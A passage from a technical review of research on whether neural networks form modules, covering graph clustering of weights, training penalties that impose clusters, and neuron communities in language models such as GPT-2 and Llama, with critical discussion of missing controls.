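The objection mainly weakens negative results. A network whose neurons don't form clear clusters, as was true of many of the small CNNs, may still be modular when divided into units other than neurons. The objection weakens positive results less, because if features were spread over neurons entirely at random, there would be little reason to expect trained MLPs to have lower n-cuts than the same networks with their weights shuffled. The ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which probably gives neurons some special status.

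### Looking for modules in other units

*The Local Interaction Basis* (2024), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a method that replaces the neurons in each layer with combinations of neurons, chosen so that each interacts with as few combinations as possible in the next layer. The method uses the Jacobian, the matrix of how strongly each value in one layer responds to each value in the layer before, and drops combinations that don't affect the output. The result is a graph whose nodes are the remaining combinations, called features, and whose edges are the interactions between them. If a network has modules that are hard to see in a graph of its neurons, they should be easier to see in this one.

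The method isolated the relevant features in two small networks, one for modular addition and one trained on CIFAR-10, and the researchers could interpret features from the graphs. It did not work well on two small language models, Tinystories-1M and GPT2-small. The interactions in these models were in some cases sparser than with principal component analysis, a standard change of basis, but they were still fairly dense, and the features were no easier to interpret. The experiment doesn't show whether these models aren't very modular or this was the wrong change of basis.

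Since 2025, another approach has divided the weights themselves. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) treats all the weights of a network as one long vector and writes it as a sum of vectors, each of which should implement one mechanism. This allows for mechanisms that span several neurons and for superposition. In the copying network above, one vector would contain the weights from u and into the first output, and the other would contain the weights from v and into the second. Both mechanisms run through both hidden neurons, but no weight belongs to both. (In general, one weight can be the sum of contributions from several mechanisms.)

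Parameter decomposition still leaves a clustering problem. The original method needs a lot of memory because each component has as many values as the network has weights. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) avoids this by finding smaller subcomponents, which researchers can later combine into full components. Deciding which subcomponents belong together is also clustering, and it will need controls just as clustering neurons does.

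*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) develops the approach further with a method it calls adversarial parameter decomposition. The method looks for the part of the parameters that is necessary and sufficient for the output on a given input, and requires all the components to sum to the original network. The paper treats modularity as a precondition, since a network without any couldn't be split into separable functional units. Networks seem to use only some of their parameters on each input, which is a reason to think the precondition holds. But using few parameters at a time is a different property from clusterability. Two components may rarely be needed for the same input and still depend heavily on each other when both are needed, so the existence of a decomposition wouldn't show that its components form weakly interacting modules.

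### Measuring information instead of weights

A more radical proposal is to define modules by the flow of information instead of by weights. In 2022, a team that began at AI Safety Camp set out to study modularity, and described its research in a sequence of posts, *Selection Theorems*. The team argued that because a network processes information, a module should be a part that exchanges little information with the rest. Under this definition, a connection to a neuron that never becomes active would not make two parts any less separate, however large its weight.

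The obvious tool is mutual information, measured in bits. But two groups can share information without exchanging any. If both look at the same digit, each reveals a lot about the other even if no connection runs between them. The team therefore proposed to intervene. One overrides the output of group B with values it normally takes, but regardless of the image, and records how group C responds:

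$$\sum_{b,c}P(b)\,P(c\mid do(b))\,\log_2\frac{P(c\mid do(b))}{P(c)}$$

Here do(b) means the experimenter has set B's output to b. If B's output has no effect on C, the two probabilities inside the logarithm are equal and the result is 0 bits.

The task with two digits shows a problem with this tentative formula. Suppose B signals to C whether the second digit is even, and C outputs "yes" if the two digits are both odd or both even. Whatever B's output is set to, C will output "yes" for half of the images, because the first digit is even half the time. The probabilities are again equal, so the formula gives 0 bits, even though C's output depends on B's signal. Applying the formula separately for even and odd first digits, then averaging, would give the correct value of 1 bit. A usable definition has to account for the information C already has, which is much harder in a real network than in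 this example.

The amount of computation is another obstacle to the information-based search. There are about 560 trillion ways to divide even 50 neurons into two groups, and each would need its own interventions. There are just as many possible divisions when minimizing the n-cut, but spectral clustering doesn't have to check each one. Testing only a sample of divisions would make the information-based search faster but introduce some error, and one could use the weights to choose which divisions to test.

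A weights-only measure also has the advantage of not depending on the choice of test images. If a group of neurons becomes active only in situations missing from the data, an information-based measure will show no exchange between the group and the rest of the network, even though the weights show that they are connected. A weight-based measure instead counts connections that never carry a signal, but that mistake is easier to correct afterwards by running the network to see which connections are used.

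## Can networks be trained to form clusters, and do those clusters specialize?

Ordinary training usually leaves an MLP only a few per cent more clusterable than the same network with its weights shuffled, so some researchers have tried to produce clusters deliberately by changing the loss or the initial weights. This works well in small fully connected networks, with little loss of accuracy. Whether the clusters have separate functions is much less clear, and one team that reported they do later reversed its conclusion.

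### A penalty on eigenvalues

The n-cut is awkward to use in a loss because training needs a quantity that changes smoothly with the weights, and the n-cut jumps whenever a neuron moves from one cluster to another. In 2021, Filan and colleagues instead penalized eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian.

Their justification is a result in graph theory, the Cheeger inequalities. For a division of the graph into X and the rest, take the weight of the edges between the two sides and divide it by the volume of the smaller side. The lowest value that any division achieves is the Cheeger constant h, and the second-smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_2$ limits it from both sides:

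$$h=\min_X\frac{W(X,\bar X)}{\min(\text{vol}(X),\text{vol}(\bar X))},\qquad \frac{\lambda_2}{2}\le h\le\sqrt{2\lambda_2}$$

The best n-cut for two clusters lies between h and 2h. If training pushes $\lambda_2$ to zero, h must also go to zero, and the network splits into two unconnected clusters. A later theorem extends this link to the k-th eigenvalue and k clusters.

The guarantee is loose when the eigenvalue is not close to zero. For example, the small parallel network has an eigenvalue of 0.18, which guarantees only that h is at most 0.60, but its actual h is 0.09.

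To get a gradient, Filan and colleagues switch to a symmetric matrix with the same eigenvalues, $L_{\text{sym}}=D^{-1/2}LD^{-1/2}$. The derivative of an eigenvalue with respect to a symmetric matrix is $uu^\top$, where u is the unit eigenvector, and the chain rule carries this back to the weights. With $f=D^{-1/2}u$, the result simplifies to

$$\frac{\partial\lambda}{\partial w_{ij}}=\text{sgn}(w_{ij})\left[(f_i-f_j)^2-\lambda\,(f_i^2+f_j^2)\right]$$

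Here $f_i$ is the coordinate that spectral clustering gives neuron i. If two connected neurons have very different coordinates, the bracket is positive and training shrinks the weight between them. If their coordinates are equal, the bracket is negative and the weight grows. The penalty therefore strengthens any division that is starting to form.

The researchers used a small MLP with three hidden layers of 64 neurons and shrank the MNIST images to 7×7 pixels because computing eigenvalues was slow. This was largely due to a coding problem that they noticed just before publication. They penalized the second, third and fourth eigenvalues and normalized the hidden neurons after every step, as described earlier. Each row of the table is an average over ten networks.

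| Penalty | Pruned | N-cut | Mean of shuffles | Below all shuffles | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| yes | no | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| no | yes | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| yes | yes | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

According to the paper's summary, the penalized networks are more clusterable in both absolute and relative terms, with little loss of accuracy. Before pruning, however, they are more clusterable only in absolute terms. The penalty lowers their n-cut by 1.09 but lowers the n-cut of their shuffled versions by 1.90, so they end up about 10% less clusterable than random arrangements of their own weights. L1 regularization had a similar effect on ordinary MLPs.

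After pruning, both claims hold, but the loss of accuracy is no longer small. The error rate rises from 6.6% to 10.4%, which means over 50% more mistakes. About 70% of the fall in n-cut also appears in the shuffled networks.

The penalty may also have produced fewer useful clusters than the n-cut suggests. Pushing three eigenvalues towards zero favours four well-separated groups, not twelve, and some of those groups could be tiny. The n-cut could have fallen from 7.11 to 5.51 because all twelve clusters improved modestly or because about three of them became completely detached. Filan and colleagues don't report the cluster sizes, which would help distinguish these cases.

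### Starting with clusters

Their other method changes only the initial weights. After the usual random initialization, they give each hidden neuron one of c tags at random. They multiply every weight between neurons with different tags by a factor β below 1, and every weight between neurons with the same tag by

$$1+(1-\beta)(c-1)$$

For the MLPs they used ten tags and β = 0.6, so the factor is 4.6 for connections between neurons with the same tag and 0.6 for the rest. About a tenth of the connections join neurons with the same tag, so the average size of the weights stays the same (0.1 × 4.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1). Training then proceeds as usual, with no further reward for clusters.

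The table compares these networks with ordinary ones, using twelve clusters and five networks per row. The shuffles are those of the networks with tags.

| Network | Pruned | N-cut, ordinary start | N-cut, tagged start | Mean of shuffles | Below all shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | no | 10.02 | 8.72 | 10.07 | 5 of 5 |
| | yes | 8.88 | 5.75 | 9.20 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, Fashion-MNIST | no | 9.88 | 8.75 | 10.02 | 5 of 5 |
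| | yes | 8.69 | 6.27 | 9.07 | 5 of 5 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | no | 10.69 | 10.53 | 10.66 | 5 of 5 |
| | yes | 10.46 | 10.15 | 10.00 | 0 of 5 |
| Small CNN, Fashion-MNIST | no | 10.64 | 10.57 | 10.66 | 5 of 5 |
| | yes | 10.38 | 10.36 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |

For MLPs, this has a far larger effect than any regularizer or choice of image task. In the pruned MNIST networks, 48% of a typical cluster's weight leaves it, compared with 74% after an ordinary start. Test accuracy is within 0.1 percentage points of the ordinary networks' in all four MLP rows.

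This initialization has little effect on the CNNs. Before pruning, they are now more clusterable than all their shuffles, but only by about 1%, and after pruning none of them are. A VGG trained on CIFAR-10 also failed every comparison. But Filan and colleagues initialized these networks with weaker clusters than the MLPs. They used β = 0.8, which makes weights within a tag 3.5 times as large as those between tags, on average, compared with 7.7 times in the MLPs. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the weaker initialization.

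The tags are random, so at the start they are unrelated to digits or clothes. Training could have broken up the tagged groups or given each one a function. Filan and colleagues measured only the weights and don't report whether the final clusters match the tags.

### A penalty on connections between fixed groups

Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, chose the groups first and then penalized connections between them, one layer of weights at a time. They split the neurons on each side of a layer into k groups and paired each input group with an output group. The score is the share of the layer's weight that runs between paired groups. It is about 1/k for random groups and 1 when only paired groups are connected. They named the penalty "enmeshment loss", which is confusing because a high score means the clusters are not enmeshed.

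An expanded paper uses squared weights and the clearer name "clusterability". In it, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, define the score and the new loss as

$$C=\frac{\sum_{i,j\text{ in the same cluster}}w_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}^2},\qquad \mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}-\lambda\,C$$

The first term of the loss is the usual penalty for wrong answers, and λ sets how strongly the loss favors clustering. The expression takes very little computation because it doesn't require calculating eigenvalues.

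Because the score squares the weights, it makes clusters look more separate than the n-cut would. After two epochs of fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, layers of Pythia-70m, a small language model, scored 0.97 with four clusters. If all the weights inside clusters were one size and all those between clusters were another, a score of 0.97 would mean that each weight between clusters was about a ninth as large as each weight inside one. There are three times as many weights between clusters, so they would still make up a quarter of the layer's total absolute weight.

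In 2024, the researchers trained for one epoch, grouped the neurons by spectral clustering, and trained for ten more epochs with the penalty. By 2025 they had found that these clusters gave a slightly better starting score, but that the gain disappeared during training. They switched to arbitrary groups of equal size, taking neurons in the order in which they were stored. This choice makes sense because hidden neurons are interchangeable before training. It also means that the clusters are not based on any structure the network would have formed by itself.

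They used the method on MLPs for MNIST, a small CNN for CIFAR-10, a one-layer transformer for modular addition, and language models. In the transformer, every component became completely clusterable while the network still solved the task perfectly. Its internal representation of the numbers had the same pattern of frequencies that earlier researchers had found in ordinary networks, which suggests that the penalty rearranged the weights without changing how the network adds.

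The 2024 preprint reports a score of 0.99 for the image networks and performance similar to the original model's, but the clusters are less isolated than that score suggests. In the CNN, the clustered layer that the researchers show connects 64 neurons to 64 others, so it contains only 4,096 of the network's roughly 267,000 weights. The layer before it has 262,144 weights and can send information about the whole image to every cluster. The final layer combines all the clusters' outputs. Clusters that span several layers, like those of Filan and colleagues, would be much more useful for dividing a network into parts.

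According to both papers, the clustered CNN classifies over 95% of images correctly in every CIFAR-10 class. This figure almost certainly refers to training images, because the network has a single convolutional layer with 16 channels, and the much larger VGGs of 2021 reached at most 91% on unseen images. The network may have memorized many of the training images, so these results don't establish that networks can form clusters without losing accuracy on new images.

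### The claim that clusters specialize by class

Golechha and colleagues tested what each cluster does with two kinds of lesion. An "ON" intervention silences every cluster except one to test whether that cluster is sufficient for recognizing a class, and an "OFF" intervention silences only one cluster to test whether it is necessary.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments with four clusters, one cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognising deer, and another for trucks. A third recognised ships and helped with aeroplanes and birds, perhaps because all three have a pointed front. The 2024 preprint and the first version of the 2025 paper concluded that clusters specialize in certain labels.

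In a later version of the 2025 paper's abstract, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues conclude that their clustered models "do not exhibit more task specialization, but do form smaller circuits". They also gave the paper a more neutral title, *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*.

The most likely reason for the reversal is a missing control. "More" implies a comparison with ordinary networks, but the earlier versions show accuracy by class only for the clustered CNN. They also lack results for random groups of the same size, which Hod and colleagues had used for every subcluster.

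Random groups of neurons could easily produce the same result. Suppose we silence all but 16 of the 64 neurons in the last hidden layer. The remaining neurons' outputs are never negative, so the network will tend to choose whichever class has the largest weights from them, whatever the image shows. If it answers "deer" for almost every image, its accuracy on deer will be close to 100%. Counting the other images it mislabels as deer would reveal the problem, but accuracy on deer is measured only on images of deer.

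The "OFF" results are stronger evidence of specialization. If the network can't recognise deer without a cluster, that cluster contributes something the others can't replace. But any quarter of the neurons may matter more for some classes than for others, so a drop in accuracy for one class still needs to be compared with the effect of removing random groups of neurons.

The first version also claimed specialization in GPT2-small, an older language model, and for this model it did compare clustered and ordinary fine-tuning. The main text says that most predictions in the clustered model need only one or two of its four clusters, while many in the ordinary model need three or four. But according to an appendix, the graph counts how many clusters *fail* to give the right answer when used alone.

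This reverses the meaning of the result. A count of one means that three of the four clusters can each make the prediction without the others. In the clustered model, only about 1% of predictions defeated all four clusters, compared with about 30% in the ordinary model. If three clusters can each do the same job, they are spares for one another, which is nearly the opposite of specialization. (The parts of the model outside the clusters also keep running, and they may be enough for many easy predictions.)

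Researchers who want specialized parts can instead decide in advance what each part should learn. Golechha and colleagues mention gradient routing, a 2024 method that does this and lets a user remove a particular ability afterwards. Because researchers choose the functions, the method can't show which ones a network would have separated without that guidance.

### Are smaller circuits easier to understand?

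The revision kept the claim about circuits. A circuit here is the set of weights left after an automated procedure removes everything a chosen behaviour doesn't need. Golechha and colleagues extracted one circuit for each class and measured each one's size as a share of the whole network.

On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network's circuits contained 61% more weights on average than the clustered network's. The difference ranged from 33% for aeroplanes to 90% for dogs. On MNIST, the ten published differences average about 38%, and the lowest is 8%.

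The circuits may not be smaller because of the clusters. The penalty makes three quarters of the weights in a layer almost useless, and a network with fewer useful weights should have smaller circuits regardless of which weights remain. In the CNN, this affects about 3,000 weights, which is a small fraction of the network but more than any circuit contains (less than 1% of the network, or fewer than 2,700 weights). A fair control would remove the same number of weights from the same layer without forming clusters.

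Sparsity can have a large effect even without dividing the model into clusters. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, describes language models in which nearly all the weights are zero. Their circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with the same performance.

A small circuit can also be misleading. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a researcher repeated the main OpenAI results and also found smaller circuits, but presented evidence that they don't match what the model computes. After heavy pruning, the remaining weights may produce the right answer in a way that the full network doesn't.

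Golechha and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect simpler representations. A layer with n neurons can represent a number of nearly independent features that grows exponentially with n. If the layer has k clusters of sizes $n_1,\dots,n_k$, they argue that the number falls from roughly

$$e^{n_1+\dots+n_k}\quad\text{to}\quad e^{n_1}+\dots+e^{n_k}$$

This would greatly reduce the number of places to look for features. But the argument works only if every feature lies inside a single cluster, and the experiments failed to find that kind of specialization. Separating the weights doesn't guarantee it, because a later layer that takes input from all the clusters can use a pattern spread over several of them.

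### Charging for length

*Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) introduced brain-inspired modular training, which imposes no fixed groups. Unlike neurons in a brain, those in an ordinary artificial network have no location. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with all their connections, changes neither the output nor the usual penalties, so nothing causes related neurons to end up near each other. Liu and colleagues conjecture that this is why artificial networks are less modular than brains.

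Their method gives each neuron a position in space, for example on a flat sheet, and adds an L1-style penalty that is higher for longer connections, much like the connection cost in biology. It also swaps neurons during training when this shortens the connections, because gradient descent changes weights gradually and can't easily move a neuron's whole role to a better position. In the small parallel network, for example, neurons c and d might be on the wrong sides, so that both strong paths cross the sheet. Swapping them shortens the paths at once without changing the network's function.

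Liu and colleagues aim for networks whose modules a person can see in a drawing, and they present such drawings for different tasks. However, short connections don't always form modules. A chain of 1,200 neurons, each connected only to the next with equal weights, has an n-cut of about 0.11 when cut into twelve equal lengths. That is lower than any trained network in the 2021 study, yet the chain's links are all alike, so there is no natural place for the boundaries. A low n-cut in a network trained this way may therefore show only that its connections are short.

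A 2024 follow-up, *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tests whether the method helps automated searches for circuits. That is useful to know, but finding a circuit quickly doesn't show that each visible module has its own function.

The 2025 navigation networks described earlier were also trained with a connection cost. They come closer to specialisation because their two modules match parts of the task that a person can recognise.

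### What imposed clusters reveal about natural ones

An MLP with an n-cut of 5.75 can classify digits as well as one with an n-cut of 8.88, so the task doesn't require weights as weakly clustered as those of ordinary MLPs. Ordinary training does little to favor clustered weights. This is encouraging for efforts to build more separable networks, at least small ones.

This result weakens the case for reading functions from the weights. An analyst who didn't know the history of the MLPs with tagged starts would find much better separated clusters in them than in ordinary MLPs, yet those clusters probably owe most of their separation to tags that the researchers assigned at random. Golechha and colleagues' results with arbitrary groups support the same conclusion, because even nearly complete separation within a layer didn't make the clusters more specialized.

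A penalty on connections can even discourage specialization. Suppose the bank charged its branches for every call to another branch. The branches would call each other less, and the log would split into cleaner groups. But a branch that used to ask another for help with mortgages would now have a reason to train its own mortgage adviser. A network with spare neurons can likewise duplicate work. Such duplication would explain the interchangeable clusters in GPT2-small, although those clusters don't prove that it happened.

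Natural clusters form in networks that were not trained to have them. The 2021 MLPs became more clusterable than copies with shuffled weights when they learned or memorized their data, but not when they learned nothing. Their clusters are therefore more likely than imposed ones to reflect the network's computation. But the imposed clusters show that good separation alone can't establish that clusters reflect the computation.

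## What is known about clusters in transformers and language models?

Filan and colleagues limited their 2021 claims to image classifiers. Most of the networks that people now want to understand are transformers, the design behind nearly all large language models. Researchers have found groups of neurons with recognisable jobs in transformers, but mostly by using the neurons' activity or gradients to form the groups. No published study appears to have repeated the shuffle test on a large language model, so nobody knows whether its weights form clusters in the 2021 sense.

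### Why the graph is hard to draw

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Inside a transformer, each token has a list of numbers called the residual stream. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, uses 768 numbers per token. Each layer reads these numbers and adds its results to them. A layer has attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward layer, a small MLP with one hidden layer that handles each token separately. In research on transformers, "neuron" usually means a unit in that hidden layer.

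In an ordinary MLP, each edge of the weight graph is a single weight. In a transformer, neurons in different layers are connected through the residual stream, which all the layers share. A neuron adds a multiple of its output vector w to the stream, and a neuron in a later layer takes the dot product of the stream with its input vector r, so their direct connection has strength r·w. Each neuron has such a connection to every neuron in every later layer.

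Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, calculates these connections for whole models, including the attention heads. The connection from a writer with output matrix W to a reader with input matrix R has the strength

$$C=\frac{\lVert RW\rVert_F}{\lVert R\rVert_F\,\lVert W\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For two neurons, C is the absolute cosine of the angle between w and r. This avoids the n-cut's problem with rescaling, because rescaling a neuron changes no angles. The price is that a neuron with tiny weights counts as much as one with large weights.

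If the directions are random, the average of C² is exactly 1/d, where d is the length of the stream. In GPT-2 small, two unrelated neurons therefore have a C of about 0.03. But a neuron in the first layer has about 34,000 neurons in later layers, and its chance connections to them add up to nearly 1,000. Ten real connections with C = 0.5 would add only 5. An n-cut of this graph would mostly measure noise unless the chance connections were removed first, and the result might then depend on the cut-off used to remove them.

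Many newer models, including Llama and Mistral, complicate the graph further with gated feed-forward layers. Each neuron in such a layer has two input vectors, g and u, and its output is

$$h=\sigma(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x)$$

A graph has to use one of these vectors or combine them. The function σ is usually a smooth variant of the ReLU, so few neurons ever have an activation of exactly zero.

The size of language models also makes it hard to find clusters in them. The graph of a 2021 MLP had 1,818 nodes, while Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 neurons. Wang counts 630 million possible connections in GPT-2 small and 130 billion in Pythia-6.9B.

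One can handle the shared stream by treating each of its numbers as a node and clustering the matrices on either side of it. But in many models one can rotate the stream, with matching changes to the weights, without affecting what the model computes. This changes all the edges, so the clusters would depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Most researchers have instead clustered the neurons within one feed-forward layer, or used activity or gradients to link neurons in different layers.

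### Groups within a feed-forward layer

In the first of these studies, *MoEfication*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021) aimed to make models faster. They used T5, a family of language models with ReLU neurons. In a version with 700 million weights, 90% of inputs activated fewer than 5% of the neurons. If neurons that are active together form groups, the model can skip most of the groups for any given input. A network built this way is called a mixture of experts.

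The researchers split each feed-forward layer into groups of 32 neurons. One method applied k-means with equal cluster sizes to the neurons' input weight vectors. Another partitioned a graph whose edges measured how strongly two neurons were active together. They also formed arbitrary groups as a control.

The table shows the accuracy of T5-Large on three tests of language understanding when it used only 20% of its feed-forward neurons. "Hindsight" means the researchers chose the groups of neurons that were most active for each input. "Predicted" means a small trained network chose the groups in advance.

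| Groups | Choice of groups | SST-2 | MNLI | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all neurons | – | 96.2% | 89.5% | 81.3% |
| arbitrary | hindsight | 95.9% | 87.3% | 80.0% |
| by weights | hindsight | 95.5% | 88.8% | 80.9% |
| by activity | hindsight | 96.3% | 89.1% | 80.8% |
| arbitrary | predicted | 94.1% | 84.1% | 75.0% |
| by weights | predicted | 95.9% | 87.5% | 78.7% |
| by activity | predicted | 95.4% | 87.5% | 79.0% |

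Zhang and colleagues conclude that transformers learn "functional partitions". Their results when groups are chosen with hindsight only weakly support this, because arbitrary groups do almost as well as clusters. Those results mainly show that few neurons matter for any one input. The clusters have a clearer advantage when the choice is predicted, about 4 percentage points on RACE. But neurons with similar input vectors respond to similar inputs almost by definition, so their activity should be easier to predict as a group. Grouping by weights works about as well as grouping by activity, as Hod and colleagues also found in most of their image classifiers.

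Two years later, largely the same team tested what such groups do (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023, *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*). They defined 576 small functions. Most were telling apart two senses of a word, and others were recognising true statements about a particular relation or performing a standard language task. For each function, they found the 1% of neurons in each layer whose activity best predicted the right answer, and checked whether these neurons were concentrated in particular groups. They called a group "functional" if it contained significantly more of these neurons than expected by chance (p < 0.001).

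| T5 | Groups | Word senses | Facts | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| untrained | random | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| trained | random | 25.2% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| trained | clusters | 33.8% | 21.4% | 12.0% |

The middle row shows why a control is necessary. A quarter of the random groups in the trained model pass as functional for word senses, although almost none should at p < 0.001. The same neurons are often good at many functions, so a random group with a few of them passes easily. The clusters are only slightly more specialized than random groups for word senses, but far more specialized for facts and tasks.

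The researchers then added noise to the clusters that best predicted the answers to four language tasks. Disturbing about 3% of the model's clusters, all in the last four layers, reduced accuracy to roughly the level of guessing. When they disturbed more than 6% of the neurons in those layers, targeting whole clusters reduced accuracy more than targeting the same number of neurons chosen individually for how well they predicted the answers. They infer that neurons in a cluster cooperate, but the result could also occur if those neurons were duplicates of one another. Accuracy also fell on five other tasks not used to choose the clusters, which suggests that the clusters matter for language tasks generally.

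These clusters also seem to form early. Their ranking on each function was largely stable after 15% of training, while the ranking of individual neurons took until about 75%. Averaging over many neurons makes any ranking more stable, but the clusters' rankings also stabilized faster than those of random groups.

### Do the groups match skills or subjects?

It would be most useful if a language model had one part for biology and another for law. In *Modularity in Transformers*, Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) looked for such parts in the language model Mistral 7B and the image classifier ViT. They selected neurons that were unusually active on one kind of text and removed enough of them to reduce next-token accuracy on that text by about 20%.

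Only some of the damage was well targeted. Removing the neurons for medical research papers reduced Mistral's score on professional medicine questions to 65% of its original value. But removing those for legal texts barely changed its score on professional law, and removing those for philosophy papers reduced accuracy on European Parliament proceedings to 44%, a much larger drop than removing the neurons for the proceedings themselves caused. The researchers don't compare these results with the effect of removing the same number of random neurons.

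Pochinkov and colleagues also clustered the neurons in each layer by their input weights, as in *MoEfication*, and compared the clusters with the neurons they had selected. In both models, the selected neurons were more concentrated in a few clusters than in a randomly initialized copy. In Mistral, the selected neurons matched the clusters better in early and late layers than in middle layers. The comparison used only one randomly initialized copy of each model and did not include random groups of neurons from the trained models.

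They were surprised that the overlaps between subjects looked similar in trained and untrained models, and suggested that some of the structure exists before training. A simpler explanation is that two sets of medical texts share many words, so they will activate similar neurons even if the weights are random. Overlap between related subjects is therefore poor evidence of learned modules.

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, used a much coarser graph, in which each node was an entire weight matrix of a Llama model or one of its variants. They pruned the model separately for each of 174 sets of questions and recorded how much of each matrix remained. They used ChatGPT 3.5 to label the skills that each question required. They then linked matrices that mattered for similar skills and found communities with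 the Louvain algorithm.

The communities differed significantly in their skills, but this result is partly circular because the researchers had used those skills to link the matrices. When they grouped the skills instead, the groups didn't match standard categories such as memory or social cognition.

A better test was to retrain only the matrices in the community associated with a skill. This changed the weights more than retraining random sets of matrices of equal size, but gave no clear advantage in accuracy. Retraining all the matrices worked best. These results are evidence against large modules for human skills, but smaller modules could exist within individual matrices, each of which contains millions of weights.

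Other studies have been narrower. *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025), which examined how transformers process rare tokens, found neither clustering nor routing. It compared the modularity of selected neurons with that of 100 random groups of equal size, but drew those groups from all the model's neurons, so they did not necessarily match the selected neurons in layer. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a "STEM neuron" in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Fixing its activity changed the model's output 3.57 times as much for science and technology questions as for social science questions. The researchers call this result preliminary. A search through many neurons is bound to find some with lopsided effects, so this ratio needs to be compared with the most extreme one expected by chance.

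*FNF* (2026) uses independent component analysis, a method from brain imaging, to find sets of neurons that are active together. These sets differ between families of language models, so they can help show whether one model derives from another, even if nobody knows what any of the sets does.

### Small groups with specific jobs

The clearest functions so far belong to much smaller groups. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched Llama-3.1-8B with ten million pieces of text. For each one, they scored every neuron by

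$$a=\left|h\,\frac{\partial \log p(\hat y)}{\partial h}\right|$$

where h is the neuron's output and $p(\hat y)$ is the probability of the model's most likely next token. This estimates how much removing the neuron would change the prediction. They linked two neurons if both ranked among the five highest in their layers unusually often for the same texts, allowing for how often each ranked there overall. Clustering this graph gave thousands of communities, which could span many layers.

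The researchers tested the communities on new texts. They counted a community as necessary if removing it substantially changed the model's predictions, and as sufficient if it preserved the predictions when they removed nearly all the other neurons in the same layers. They also checked that those layers mattered for the prediction.

One community of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model choose a word starting with a vowel after "an". On 8,000 texts ending in "an", the model's first choice had a mean probability of 0.57, and removing these neurons changed that probability by 0.42 on average. When the researchers kept the six neurons and four that are almost always active, but removed the other 86,000 or so in those layers, the probability changed by only 0.08. Removing six random neurons had almost no effect.

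The random control is weak because most neurons in such a large model probably have little effect on any one text. Six other neurons with high scores on the same texts would be a much stricter control. Even so, the sufficiency result is impressive, and the group's function is clear.

The six neurons also appear to be partly interchangeable, since removing any one does almost no damage while removing several does a lot. A group of near-duplicate neurons can therefore have a specific function.

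Other communities close brackets, choose between "is" and "are" after "there", or suppress the word "fraction". One community with eight neurons does addition, and another with 42 does multiplication. The most common kind of community has fewer than ten neurons in two or three layers and handles particular words or phrases. These functions are far narrower than "biology" or "reasoning".

Communities explained part of the prediction for 10.3% of the new texts, counting any text where a community accounted for the contribution of even one layer. The figure falls to 8.7% if at least four layers are required, and to 3.3% for at least twelve. The search also had many chances to succeed, because it used six sets of communities and tested each one on every run of consecutive layers in its list. It would help to compare the 10.3% with the coverage of random groups drawn from neurons that often score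 highly.

The members of a community found by this method don't have to be connected to each other. Six neurons can all respond to the word "an" and make words starting with a vowel more likely without sending each other any signals. A search for strong internal connections could easily miss this shared function.

### Evidence from the weights

Wang's graph comes closer to the original project because it depends only on weights. Between 70% and 89% of pairs of attention heads are aligned either much more or much less than chance predicts. In GPT-2, the heads form communities. One contains all five known induction heads, which let the model repeat whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Lesioning this community reduced the model's ability to copy from its context by 94.7%.

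The weights-only method grouped heads with a known shared function, which is encouraging. The lesion result is weaker evidence, because removing the five induction heads alone should do much of the damage. Wang also found a two-dimensional part of the residual stream whose removal destroyed 82% to 96% of this ability in six models. So the function may depend as much on a channel that many heads share as on any particular group of heads.

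*The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) reports that positive modularity appeared during training in the weights of a language model designed to resemble a network of interacting neurons. This is weak evidence of clusters, because the best division of a random graph usually has positive modularity too.

Transformers with very sparse weights might be more likely to have separate parts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI's researchers found that removing the small circuit for a task severely impaired performance on it, even with the rest of the network intact. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights individually have an understandable role, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models.

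Sparse training therefore seems to make individual pieces easier to understand, although there are doubts about whether the circuits are faithful. But the researchers found each circuit by starting from a task, which doesn't show that the circuits are separate modules. For that, different tasks would have to use mostly different weights, and removing one circuit would have to leave the other tasks intact. A low n-cut in a sparse transformer wouldn't be enough evidence either, because sparsity also lowers the n-cut of shuffled networks, as the results for pruned MLPs showed.

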